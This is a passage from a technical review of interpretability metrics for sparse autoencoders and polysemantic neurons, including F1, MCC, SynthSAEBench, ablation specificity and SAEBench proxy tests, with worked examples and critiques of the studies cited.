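F1 also depends on which feature a neuron is matched to. Neuron B's weights have a cosine of 0.71 with f3 and −0.71 with f2, so the two features tie in absolute value. If B is matched to f2, its F1 drops from 0.95 to 0, because B never fires when f2 is present. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only positive cosines, and it pairs each latent with a different feature. It also reports "Rare F1", the average over the least frequent quarter of features, since an overall average can hide failures on rare ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks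 Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes another rule, which matches each latent to the feature it correlates with best. F1 scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Several latents may share a best match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with uniqueness, the number of different features among the best matches divided by the number of latents. A uniqueness of 1 means no two latents share a best match, but the latents can still be mixtures. If the ties in the example network go to f1 for A and f3 for B, uniqueness is 1 even though both neurons mix two features evenly.

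Uniqueness also needs a chance baseline. If each of 4,096 latents were matched at random to one of 16,384 features, about 3,620 different features would appear among the matches, for a uniqueness of 0.88.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend those sizes for their benchmark, SynthSAEBench. Its 16,384 feature directions share 768 dimensions. The directions are random and then adjusted to reduce overlap, but the absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbor still averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

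The benchmark generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. Decide which features fire, using correlated random numbers so that some features tend to occur together.
2. Draw a strength for each firing feature.
3. Switch off any feature whose parent is absent, keep at most one child of each parent, and scale the child's strength with the parent's.
4. Add up the feature directions, weighted by strength, and add a constant vector.

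The parent-child rule is modeled on concepts such as "dog" and "animal". Every dog is an animal, and no animal is both a dog and a bird. The rule applies to 10,880 features, arranged in 128 trees with four children per parent. Frequencies range from 0.05 to 40 percent, and an example contains 34 features on average.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million examples each. They used only one latent for every four features because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

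#### Detection

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88. Their training requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the input without the others, then the first 512, and so on, which pushes common features into the early latents. For comparison, supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the true labels, had an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features.

This comparison favors the probes because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximize its F1, but counted a latent as firing at any activation above zero. It also favors the SAE, whose score is an average over latents, so features that no latent represents do not lower it.

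When more latents were active per example, the recall component of F1 rose and the precision component fell. One would expect this if a looser limit on activity lets latents respond to weaker evidence, so that they catch more true occurrences but also more interference from other features.

*Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes having the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments on the benchmark in a loop. Within about two days, with some human suggestions, it raised F1 to 0.97, above the previous best of 0.88 and level with the probes. It also raised MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin suspects that some of the gain is specific to this synthetic dataset, and early tests on language models gave mixed results.

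In a comment on the post, another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 from a method that also came from Claude agents. After the usual encoding, it switches off any active latent that the reconstruction does not need. Its score is higher than the probes', which is possible because linear probes are not an upper limit. Vafaii and colleagues prove, for binary, independent features with Gaussian noise, that if a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is present. The right conclusion about one feature depends on whether an overlapping feature already explains the same activity, which a single weighted sum cannot generally capture.

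#### Where firing and direction come apart

F1 can be nearly perfect while MCC stays well below 1. To find how high MCC could go, Chanin replaced the encoder with the true feature activations and trained only a decoder with 4,096 directions. The MCC was still only about 0.87. The decoder can reduce its error by mixing in the other 12,288 features, which have no directions of their own, much like the earlier latent that fired exactly for f1 but had learned v1 + 0.8·v2.

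When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE design. They suggest that strong occurrences make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference. Whether the SAEs appear to have improved or worsened therefore depends on which score a researcher reports.

Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean higher MCC or F1. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best fit the part of the activation vector still unexplained, reconstructed the data best but had poor MCC and F1. When the researchers increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance even as their MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less. More overlap gives Matching Pursuit more ways to fit a vector with the wrong latents,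 much as the 20 random directions did in the earlier calculation.

Vafaii and colleagues found that a flexible encoder can avoid this problem. Their method, BeFOND, has no separate encoder. It repeatedly adjusts its estimate of which features are present, so that latents with overlapping directions compete. With one latent for every feature, it had a higher MCC, F1 and Rare F1 than all the other methods they tested. The F1 comparison is slightly uneven because a BeFOND latent counted as firing only when its probability was above 0.5, while an ordinary SAE latent counted as firing at any positive activation.

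### Board positions as known features

All these results come from activation vectors that researchers generated directly. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied firing tests to trained networks in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on transcripts of Othello games, and labelled every position by the rules of the game.

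The main features were statements about single squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (64 squares × 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128 (64 squares × 2 colors). For chess, the researchers also listed strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained SAEs on the activations after the sixth of eight layers and calculated two scores.

*Coverage* finds the latent with the highest F1 for each property and averages these values:

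coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ_g max_i F1(latent i, property g)

where G is the list of properties. A latent counts as firing if its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum, and the researchers tried ten values of t from 0 to 0.9 and used the best.

*Board reconstruction* tests whether the latents together reveal the position. In 1,000 games, the researchers found every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a property whenever any of its high-precision latents fired, and calculated the F1 of the predicted board.

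| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs scored much lower on models with random weights, so they had found something that training put into the models. The probes recovered nearly all the information about the board from the activations, so the SAEs missed some of it.

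Coverage was much lower than reconstruction because a latent can be precise without covering a whole property. Suppose a latent fires exactly when a knight is on f3 and the king has castled, and the king has castled in 30 percent of positions with a knight on f3. The latent's precision for the knight is 1, but its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.46. Other latents can detect the knight in the remaining positions, so the board reconstruction can still be good.

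Neither score measures polysemanticity directly. In coverage, one latent can be the best match for several properties, and reconstruction uses a latent for every property the latent predicts precisely. In the example network, with all features at 10 percent and a firing threshold of zero, coverage is (0.69 + 0.69 + 0.95)/3 = 0.78, and the first two terms both come from neuron A.

The low coverage could also mean that the model uses features nobody listed, such as "knight on f3 with a castled king". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own ideas about the game.

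The test does not require an SAE. The companion post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that ordinary neurons in the Othello model did surprisingly well, which suggests that some encode parts of the board directly.

### Removing a unit

A unit can fire at the right times even if the network's output does not depend on it. Ablation tests for this dependence by setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring what changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used this test to check SAE latents that had matched true features by cosine similarity.

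The audit started with the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, using 32 features in eight dimensions. Each feature was present 5 percent of the time, and some mattered more than others for the training loss. The model represented 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs, each with 128 latents, on the eight hidden values. One kept four latents active per example and the other kept 13.

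For each of the 22 features, the audit had four steps:

1. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction.
2. Present the feature alone in 500 examples and record how often the latent fires.
3. Set the latent to zero, decode the result and pass it through the toy model's output layer.
4. Compare the change in the feature's own output with the changes in the other outputs.

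The last step gives the ablation specificity:

specificity = (average drop in the feature's output) / (average absolute change in the other outputs)

Bal interprets a value near 1 as general damage and a high value as a precise effect. But the denominator is an average over all the other features, most of which a latent may not affect. If removing a latent lowers the outputs of k of the n features equally and does not affect the rest, the specificity is (n − 1)/(k − 1). With 32 features, a latent that affects two of them equally scores 31, which looks very specific. The same latent would score only 2 in a network with three features.

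Using the sum of the other changes instead of their average would remove this dependence. For example, a specificity of 169 with 32 features means that the other 31 outputs together changed 31/169, or about 18 percent, as much as the target.

#### What the audit found

Bal ran the audit twice. The second run used stricter settings to make the results exactly repeatable.

| Run | Active latents | Features with a match of at least 0.90 | Matched latents that never fired | Median specificity |
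|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 169 |
| First | 13 | About 11 percent | 17 of 22 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 134 |
| Second | 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 | 68 |

In both runs of the SAE with four active latents, two latents had an absolute cosine above 0.999 with a feature but never fired for it. Removing them had no effect because their activations were already zero.

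The figure of 17 out of 22 is a share of all matches, most of which were poor, although the abstract describes it as 77 percent of features that passed a cosine of 0.90. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. In the second run, the same kind of SAE recovered 18 features instead of two or three, so these rates vary a lot between training runs. The two medians for this SAE are not comparable, because the second run's median includes only matches above 0.90.

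Cosine partly predicted the effect of ablation. In the first run, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.66 across both SAEs. In the second run, among latents that fired, it was 0.86 for the SAE with four active latents and 0.47 for the one with 13. These estimates are rough because each group had about 20 latents, but cosine seems to have been less reliable for the worse SAE.

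#### Opposite features

The nearly perfect matches that never fired came from antipodal pairs of features, such as features 1 and 8, whose directions had a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE had a latent along the direction of feature 1 that fired every time feature 1 was present, and removing it had a specificity of 535. Because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, the same latent was also the best match for feature 8, although it could never fire for that feature. Antipodal pairs accounted for all the matches above 0.90 that never fired in the second run.

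I think these cases are better evidence of the problem with ignoring the sign, a weakness MCC shares, than of a gap between learning a feature's direction and detecting it. The audit also tested only the best match for each feature, so another latent with a slightly lower cosine might have fired for feature 8.

Most of the 17 silent latents in the first run were silent for a different reason. Bal found that other latents consistently ranked above them in the TopK selection. This failure does involve the encoder, and comparing decoder directions cannot detect it.

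Bal also tested the reverse of ablation by forcing latents on when their features were absent. Setting the latent for features 1 and 8 to a negative activation raised the output of feature 8 with a specificity of 310. The latent's direction can therefore be used to add feature 8, although its firing never indicates that feature 8 is present.

A small check on GPT-2 used 83 hand-written concepts and a lower cosine threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

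A latent can have high ablation specificity without being monosemantic. Bal measured specificity with only the matched feature present, so a latent that also fires for a second feature can still score high if it adds only the first feature's direction to the reconstruction. Such a latent would have low precision, because it would often fire without the first feature.

### Thresholds, strengths and combinations

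Precision and recall require a threshold for firing, and changing it can change what a unit appears to detect. Neuron A reaches its maximum of 2 when f1 and f2 are both present. If it counts as firing only above half its maximum, it fires only when both features are present. If each feature occurs independently 10 percent of the time, the neuron's precision for f1 is then 1 and its recall is 0.1, so its F1 score drops from 0.69 to 0.18.

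These scores also treat features as either present or absent, which can penalize pure neurons. For example, two monosemantic neurons from Jermyn and colleagues start to fire at feature strengths of about 0.4 and 0.8. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the neurons have recalls of 0.6 and 0.2. Both have perfect precision because each responds to only one feature, but their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.33. A low F1 can therefore mean that a neuron ignores weak signals, so precision and recall should be checked separately before calling it mixed.

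F1 against a single feature also poorly describes a unit that detects a combination of features. In a thesis on a smaller version of Othello, Zhang (2026) instead fitted a decision tree to each latent to predict when it fires from several known properties of the game. The latents came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate one part of a network instead of reconstructing its activations. In the first layer, the trees predicted 58.1 percent of latents with an F1 above 0.99. This is good evidence that people can describe when those latents fire, but it doesn't show that they are monosemantic, because a tree with the rule "f1 or f2" would predict neuron A perfectly.

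Finally, the test data must contain the combinations of features that matter. Bal presented features one at a time, which can make a latent look more dependable than it is. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the latents that fire when two known features are both present with those that fire for either feature alone. With ten features in the dataset, hardly any new latents fired for the pair, but some that fired for one feature alone stopped firing. Neuron B likewise stops firing when f2 is added to f3.

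A test with many combinations of features may not be enough if they all resemble the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues left certain combinations out of training and found that SAEs were worse at identifying the active features in those combinations. The optimization with the true directions, described earlier, still identified those features almost perfectly.

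## Using known features to check metrics that do not need them

Researchers cannot calculate MCC or F1 against the true features of a language model, because nobody has a list of them. They judge SAEs with proxy metrics instead, and they can test these proxies on synthetic data. To do this, they train several SAEs on data with known features, compute both the proxy and a true-feature score for each SAE, and check whether the two scores rank the SAEs in the same order.

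Two studies from 2026 examined the proxies in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs. The main ones work as follows:

- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier to detect a property, such as the language of a text, from only a few latents.
- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as one profession, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for related classes.
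- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that may rely on a misleading cue, such as gender instead of profession. It removes the latents most associated with the cue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
- *Automated interpretation* uses one language model to describe when a latent fires and another to predict its firing from that description.
- *RAVEL* tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing other facts about it.

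### Proxies compared with true features

Chanin tested sparse probing, TPP and SCR on the synthetic activations of SynthSAEBench. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text, so this method cannot check them. The test used 35 SAEs, from five designs at seven sparsity levels. Each SAE had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and Chanin assumed it should represent roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones.

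The synthetic tasks imitated those in SAEBench. In the sparse probing tasks, a classifier had to detect either a single feature or a combination, such as two features firing together, because a human concept may correspond to several features in the model. Some tasks used only rarer features that the SAEs were not expected to represent. These tasks served as a negative control, since a good proxy should not track an SAE's quality through features the SAE does not contain.

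The table gives the rank correlation between each proxy and the two true-feature scores, using features the SAEs should represent. The usual settings are 16 latents for sparse probing and 10 for TPP and SCR.

| Proxy | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
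| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best. Its correlation with MCC stayed between about 0.5 and 0.9 with 1, 4 or 16 latents, and never exceeded 0.23 for single features in the negative control. But the score saturates. With 16 latents, classifiers for single features were over 99 percent accurate on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

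The example network shows how a mixed unit can score well. Suppose each feature is independently present 10 percent of the time, and a classifier must detect f1 from neuron A alone, in data where half the examples contain f1. Neuron A always fires when f1 is present. When f1 is absent, it fires only in the 10 percent of those examples that contain f2, so the classifier is right 95 percent of the time. The same neuron detects f2 just as well, and the score does not penalize it for responding to both. As with the F1 score, A scores even higher when f2 is rarer.

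TPP did not correlate with MCC at its usual setting. The correlation rose when more latents were removed, but it was even higher in the negative control (0.75 with 100 latents, compared with 0.46 for features the SAEs should represent). Chanin suspects that TPP picks up some kind of mixing between represented and unrepresented features.

At its usual setting, SCR seems reasonable when only trained SAEs are compared, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin built this "oracle" with latents that had the directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and fired exactly when those features did, so its MCC and F1 were both 1. SCR's correlation with MCC turned negative (−0.31) with 50 latents removed and reached −0.64 with 500. This is probably because a good SAE stores the misleading cue in very few latents, so removing 500 mostly deletes other information that the classifier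 needs. An SAE that spreads each feature over many latents may lose less.

Chanin recommends avoiding TPP and SCR, and cites three variants of the synthetic data on which SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This part of the evidence is weak because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a random ordering of five items reaches a rank correlation of at least 0.90 about once in 24 tries. The variants also weaken the case for sparse probing, because its correlation in the negative control rose to about 0.7 when features fired more often or varied more in strength.

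Tests on the language model Gemma-2-2B gave further reasons for caution. TPP with 50 or more latents declined as training continued for all four SAEs that Chanin followed. Scores also changed with the random seed. One SAE's average TPP score with 50 latents was 0.094, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably different. For a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.008 was enough.

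### What the true-feature scores reward

Chanin counted a proxy as successful if it tracked either MCC or F1, but these two scores favor different SAEs. As the number of active latents increased, MCC rose slightly or leveled off, while F1 fell in four of the five designs and peaked at about 25 to 30 active latents in the fifth. F1 penalizes a latent for firing too often, whereas MCC compares only directions. Sparse probing also tolerates excess firing because its classifier can learn a threshold for each latent. This may explain why sparse probing follows MCC more closely.

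Whether a score is checked against MCC or F1 makes a large difference here because the SAEs of each design differed mainly in sparsity. A score that only counted active latents would tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. Sparse probing for single features and TPP with 500 latents both show this pattern. Comparing only SAEs with the same number of active latents would show how much of each correlation is due to something other than sparsity.

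One of Chanin's degraded controls shuffles an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, so each latent fires as before but adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. This cannot change either true-feature score, because MCC can match directions to features in any order and F1, as Chanin defines it, uses only firing. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing and automated interpretation did not detect the damage either. The two proxies that Chanin rejects did, with SCR falling from 0.21 to about 0 and TPP from 0.05 to almost 0.

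Another control used an SAE with random weights and the usual number of active latents. Sparse probing still reached 74 percent accuracy on it, compared with 86 percent on the trained SAE, so 74 percent is closer to a baseline than to a modest success. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem in the chess tests. In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, board reconstruction still scored 0.52 because pieces on their starting squares are easy to guess. Leaving out those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

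### A monotonicity test for real SAEs

Mencattini and colleagues looked for a test that would work without knowing the true features. Their theorem implies that tightening the limits on active latents and reconstruction error cannot lower the minimum achievable polysemanticity. From this they derived a condition on pairs of trained SAEs.

Suppose SAE i has no more active latents and no higher error than SAE j, and is strictly better in at least one respect. According to the test, a faithful measure of polysemanticity should not give i a lower value than j. The violation rate V is the share of such pairs that a measure gets the wrong way round:

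V = (number of pairs in which i gets the lower polysemanticity) / (number of qualifying pairs)

A faithful measure would have V = 0, and a random one about 0.5. Mencattini and colleagues applied the test to nine SAEBench proxies, using published Gemma SAEs and their published scores. For TopK SAEs, automated interpretation did worst, with 89 percent of pairs inverted, and sparse probing did best, with 35 percent inverted.

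The step from the theorem to the test is faulty. The theorem concerns the purest SAE that could exist within certain limits, while the test compares SAEs that somebody happened to train. Consider two SAEs whose true polysemanticity is known:

| | Active latents | Error | True polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE i | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SAE j | 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The test counts this pair as a violation, even though the measure is the true polysemanticity. The pair doesn't contradict the theorem, because SAE i also satisfies the looser limits of 40 active latents and an error of 0.3. The lowest polysemanticity achievable within those limits is therefore at most 0.1, and SAE j does not reach that minimum.

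The theorem holds for any number assigned to an SAE, so no proxy can violate it. The pairwise test also requires each trained SAE to be about as pure as its limits allow, but ordinary training minimizes error rather than polysemanticity. For example, the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues reconstructed their input about equally well but differed greatly in how many features they recovered.

The order the test requires may even be wrong. Among TopK SAEs of the same size, allowing more active latents usually lowers the error, so two of them rarely form a qualifying pair. Many pairs probably consist of a large SAE and a small one, since SAEBench includes three sizes and larger SAEs usually reconstruct better at the same sparsity. For these pairs, the test requires the larger SAE to be at least as polysemantic as the smaller one. But in Mencattini and colleagues' example with three features and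 two latents, merging features helps because there are too few latents, which suggests that the smaller SAE could be the more polysemantic one.

The results for ReLU SAEs add to this suspicion. Eight of the nine proxies, including sparse probing, inverted more than 70 percent of the pairs. All eight may be poor measures, but they could also reflect a real difference in quality between the SAEs in each pair. Mencattini and colleagues say that passing the test would not validate a proxy and that their audit does not measure interpretability definitively. Applying the test to the true polysemanticity of SAEs trained on synthetic data would show whether even a perfect measure can pass.

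Automated interpretation has a more basic problem as a measure of polysemanticity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that it tests whether a description can convey everything a latent responds to, but does not count the concepts involved. The rule "f1 or f2" would let neuron A score as well as a pure neuron, as with the decision trees for Othello. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also reports that choices in the interpretation pipeline dominate the variance in scores.

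### Agreement and conflict between the two audits

The table puts the two studies side by side. The correlations are for each proxy's usual setting.

| Proxy | Correlation with MCC, synthetic data | V, TopK SAEs | V, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| SCR | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Automated interpretation | Not testable | 0.89 | 0.99 |

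For TopK SAEs, both studies found that sparse probing is the best of the three proxies they have in common and that TPP is no better than chance. Neither study gives a good reason to rely on SCR, although its correlation at its usual setting is fairly high. The agreement about sparse probing does not extend to ReLU SAEs.

The studies also judge proxies by different standards. Chanin compares them with MCC and F1, but an SAE with duplicate latents can have both low polysemanticity and a low MCC, so a proxy could track one and not the other. Chanin recommends reporting automated interpretation by default because its scores are repeatable and improve during training, while Mencattini and colleagues rank it last.

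These two verdicts follow partly from opposite requirements. Chanin expects a good metric to improve as an SAE trains. During training, the error usually falls while the number of active latents can stay fixed, so an earlier and a later version of an SAE can form a qualifying pair for Mencattini and colleagues' monotonicity test, which requires that the later version not appear purer. A single score used for both quality and purity therefore passes Chanin's check but fails the monotonicity test if it improves steadily during training.

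### Counting a neuron's components

Other proxies score individual neurons by grouping the inputs that activate them. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, introduced the Polysemanticity Index (PSI) for image classifiers. PSI takes four steps:

1. Find the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most.
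2. Turn each patch into a vector with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and divide the vectors into two to five clusters.
3. Measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match class labels, and how clearly one text description fits each cluster.
4. Compare each of these three scores with its values for randomized data, convert it to a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the three numbers.

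Gupta and Kumar checked PSI without known features. In the last stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, a real neuron had a higher PSI than randomized data in about 99 percent of comparisons. They also pasted patches into images and found that patches from the matching cluster raised a neuron's activation, whereas patches from its other cluster lowered it. This suggests that the clusters affect the neuron's activation, but not that they are unrelated features. For example, the fur neuron from earlier could have one cluster of dogs and another of bears.

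Gupta and Kumar describe making the randomized data for cluster separation by rotating all the vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The rotated vectors should therefore be as well separated as the originals, apart from chance differences in the clustering. It is hard to see how cluster separation alone could perfectly distinguish real neurons from randomized data, as they report it does for the last stage.

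Gupta and Kumar did use known features for their next index, in *DPMI* (2026). The Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index (DPMI) fits a mixture of bell-shaped Gaussian distributions for each neuron and estimates how many components the mixture needs. PSI considers only two to five clusters, but a Dirichlet process does not require a limit in advance. The model has infinitely many potential components, though any finite dataset occupies only a finite number of them (*Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks*, 2026).

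One can picture the components' weights as pieces of a stick of length 1. The first component gets a random share of the stick, the second a random share of what remains, and so on. A parameter α controls how quickly the stick runs out. Before the model takes the data's actual values into account, the expected number of occupied components for n data points is

Σ_{i=1}^{n} α/(α + i − 1)

With α = 1, this is about 4.5 for 50 data points and 7.5 for 1,000. The data can change the estimate considerably, but the count can still depend on α and the sample size. DPMI also weights the count by how distinct the components are, using the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap, so splitting one group into several nearly identical components adds little to the score.

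On a toy benchmark with known polysemanticity, DPMI had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true values and outperformed seven other measures. Gupta and Kumar then tested DPMI on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such networks can represent numbers as waves, so Fourier analysis, which separates a response into waves of different frequencies, provided an independent ground truth. DPMI's correlation with that ground truth was only 0.255.

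For a rough comparison, suppose the scores and the truth follow a joint normal distribution. A correlation of 0.755 then means that the index puts about 78 percent of neuron pairs in the right order, and 0.255 means about 59 percent, where guessing would give 50. The weaker correlation is statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁸), but a correlation of this size reaches that level with only about 500 neurons. It may be enough for comparing averages over many neurons, but it is too weak for judging a single one.

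The drop suggests that the toy benchmark suited DPMI's assumptions better than the transformer did. A mixture of separate groups naturally describes features that are either present or absent, but a wave need not form a single group. For instance, a neuron that follows one wave with five peaks responds most strongly around five different numbers, so grouping its strongest inputs by number could give five components for one feature. Whether or not DPMI fails in this way, a high score on toy data shows that a metric can work under favorable conditions, but is weak evidence of how it will perform when features take another form.

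Gupta and Kumar call the Dirichlet process prior essential because removing it lowered the correlation by 0.040 to 0.045. That drop is less than a tenth of the difference in correlation between the two benchmarks, so the choice of benchmark mattered far more than the prior.

They also found higher DPMI scores in language models than in vision models across six architectures. Neither benchmark supports this comparison, because a score can rank neurons correctly within each network and still be too high for every neuron in one of them. Words with several meanings could cause such an error. In the word-sense data of *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form rather than showing different concepts.

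## Where the metrics disagree and what each assumes

Two of these metrics, applied correctly to the same neuron, can lead to opposite conclusions. The table compares each metric's assumptions. "Coefficient" means the metric uses how strongly a feature is present, while "event" means it uses only whether the feature is on or off.

| Metric | A feature is | Ground truth needed | Knowledge of the input mapping | Inhibition counts? | Frequency or correlation matters? | Scores |
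|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Input coordinate | Feature list | Known and linear | Yes, as overlap | No | Features |
| Activation ratio | Event that can occur alone | Feature list, full strengths | Single-feature inputs | No | No | Neurons |
| Gradient count, linear network | Coefficient | Feature list, scales | Known and linear | Yes | No | Neurons |
| Gradient count, integrated gradients | Coefficient | Feature list, scales | Single-feature inputs | Only if the neuron is active at the baseline | No | Neurons |
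| Gradient count, sampled derivatives | Coefficient | Feature list, scales | Known and differentiable | Yes | Yes, through the sample | Neurons |
| Class selectivity index, precision | Label | One label per example | None | No | Yes | Neurons |
| Informedness, F1 | Label or event | Labels for every example | None | As missed occurrences | Yes | Neuron–feature pairs |
| DCI disentanglement | Coefficient | Coefficients for every example | None | Yes | Yes | Neurons |
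| DCI completeness, mutual information gap | Coefficient | Coefficients for every example | None | Yes | Yes | Features |
| Polysemanticity score | Direction | True directions | Linear up to the layer | Yes | No | Neurons or latents |
| Nearest-match cosine | Direction | True directions | Linear up to the layer | Yes | No | Features |
| MCC from directions | Direction | True directions | Linear up to the layer | Yes | No | Matched pairs |
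| MCC from activations | Coefficient | Coefficients for every example | None | Yes | Yes | Matched pairs |
| Ablation specificity | Event with its own output | Feature list, one output per feature | Single-feature inputs | No | No | Latents |

A "no" under frequency or correlation applies to a network that has finished training. The training data still influence which weights the network learns.

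The input mapping and frequency columns are closely linked. An experimenter who knows the input mapping can choose the test inputs or work from the weights, so the score need not depend on how often features occur. An experimenter who has only labelled examples must accept the feature frequencies in those examples.

The next table lists the scores of the example network's neurons, A = ReLU(f1 + f2) and B = ReLU(f3 − f2). Percentages are the share of examples in which each feature is present.

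| Metric | Score of a pure neuron | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Gradient count, ReLUs ignored | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient count, integrated gradients | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient count, sampled derivatives | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement, absolute weights | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
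| DCI disentanglement, best linear estimates | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DCI formula on mutual information, 50% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| DCI formula on mutual information, 5% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Polysemanticity score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with matched feature, 50% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Correlation with matched feature, 5% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| F1, 10% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| F1, f2 at 0.1%, others at 10% | 1 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |

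Neuron A looks mixed in every row except the last. Neuron B ranges from perfectly pure to an even mixture.

### Neurons or features

Capacity, completeness and the mutual information gap score features rather than neurons, and they disagree about f2. It has the highest capacity of the three features (2/3), but the lowest completeness (0) and the lowest gap (0.19). Both neurons have a weight on f2, which makes its column longer and raises its capacity. Completeness and the gap are highest when only one neuron carries a feature, so having f2 on both neurons lowers them.

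Features can score well even when neurons are mixed. In the pair rotated by 45 degrees, both features had capacity 1, although one neuron fired for either of them.

In trained models, disentanglement can also be high while completeness is low. *From Isolation to Entanglement* found this in SAEs trained on two language models' activations for generated sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). Most latents were sensitive to one concept, but classifiers generally needed about ten latents before their accuracy levelled off. The low completeness does not indicate polysemanticity here, because the concepts were split across latents rather than mixed within them.

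### Firing, influence and use

The scores for B differ mainly because f2 can switch B off but never makes it fire. Tests that activate one feature at a time miss this effect, while metrics based on weights or sampled derivatives count it in full. F1 falls in between because it depends on how often f2 and f3 occur together.

Neither firing nor influence shows what the rest of the network does with a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes this in its definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if inputs with either of two distinct concepts activate it strongly, and if changing those activations affects the model's behavior associated with both concepts. B does not qualify because f2 alone never activates it. A meets the condition on activations, but we cannot check the condition on behavior because the example network has no output. If a later layer used A only to answer questions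 about f1, A would not be polysemantic under this definition, even though it fires equally for both features.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* directly tested how selectively latents steer a model. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", the researchers set the latent that correlated best with it to five times its maximum activation. They then measured how much this changed a final-layer probe's estimate of every concept. Selectivity is the change in the estimate for the target value divided by the total change in the estimates for unrelated values.

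With weakly correlated concepts, ReLU SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M had an average selectivity of 0.29, and TopK SAEs had 0.84. At 0.29, the unrelated changes add up to more than three times the intended one. This low selectivity was not apparent from the high disentanglement scores.

Steering this strongly pushes the model well outside its normal range, which may explain some of the side effects. Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects must have come from single latents affecting several concepts, not from interactions between latents.

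### Weights or behavior on data

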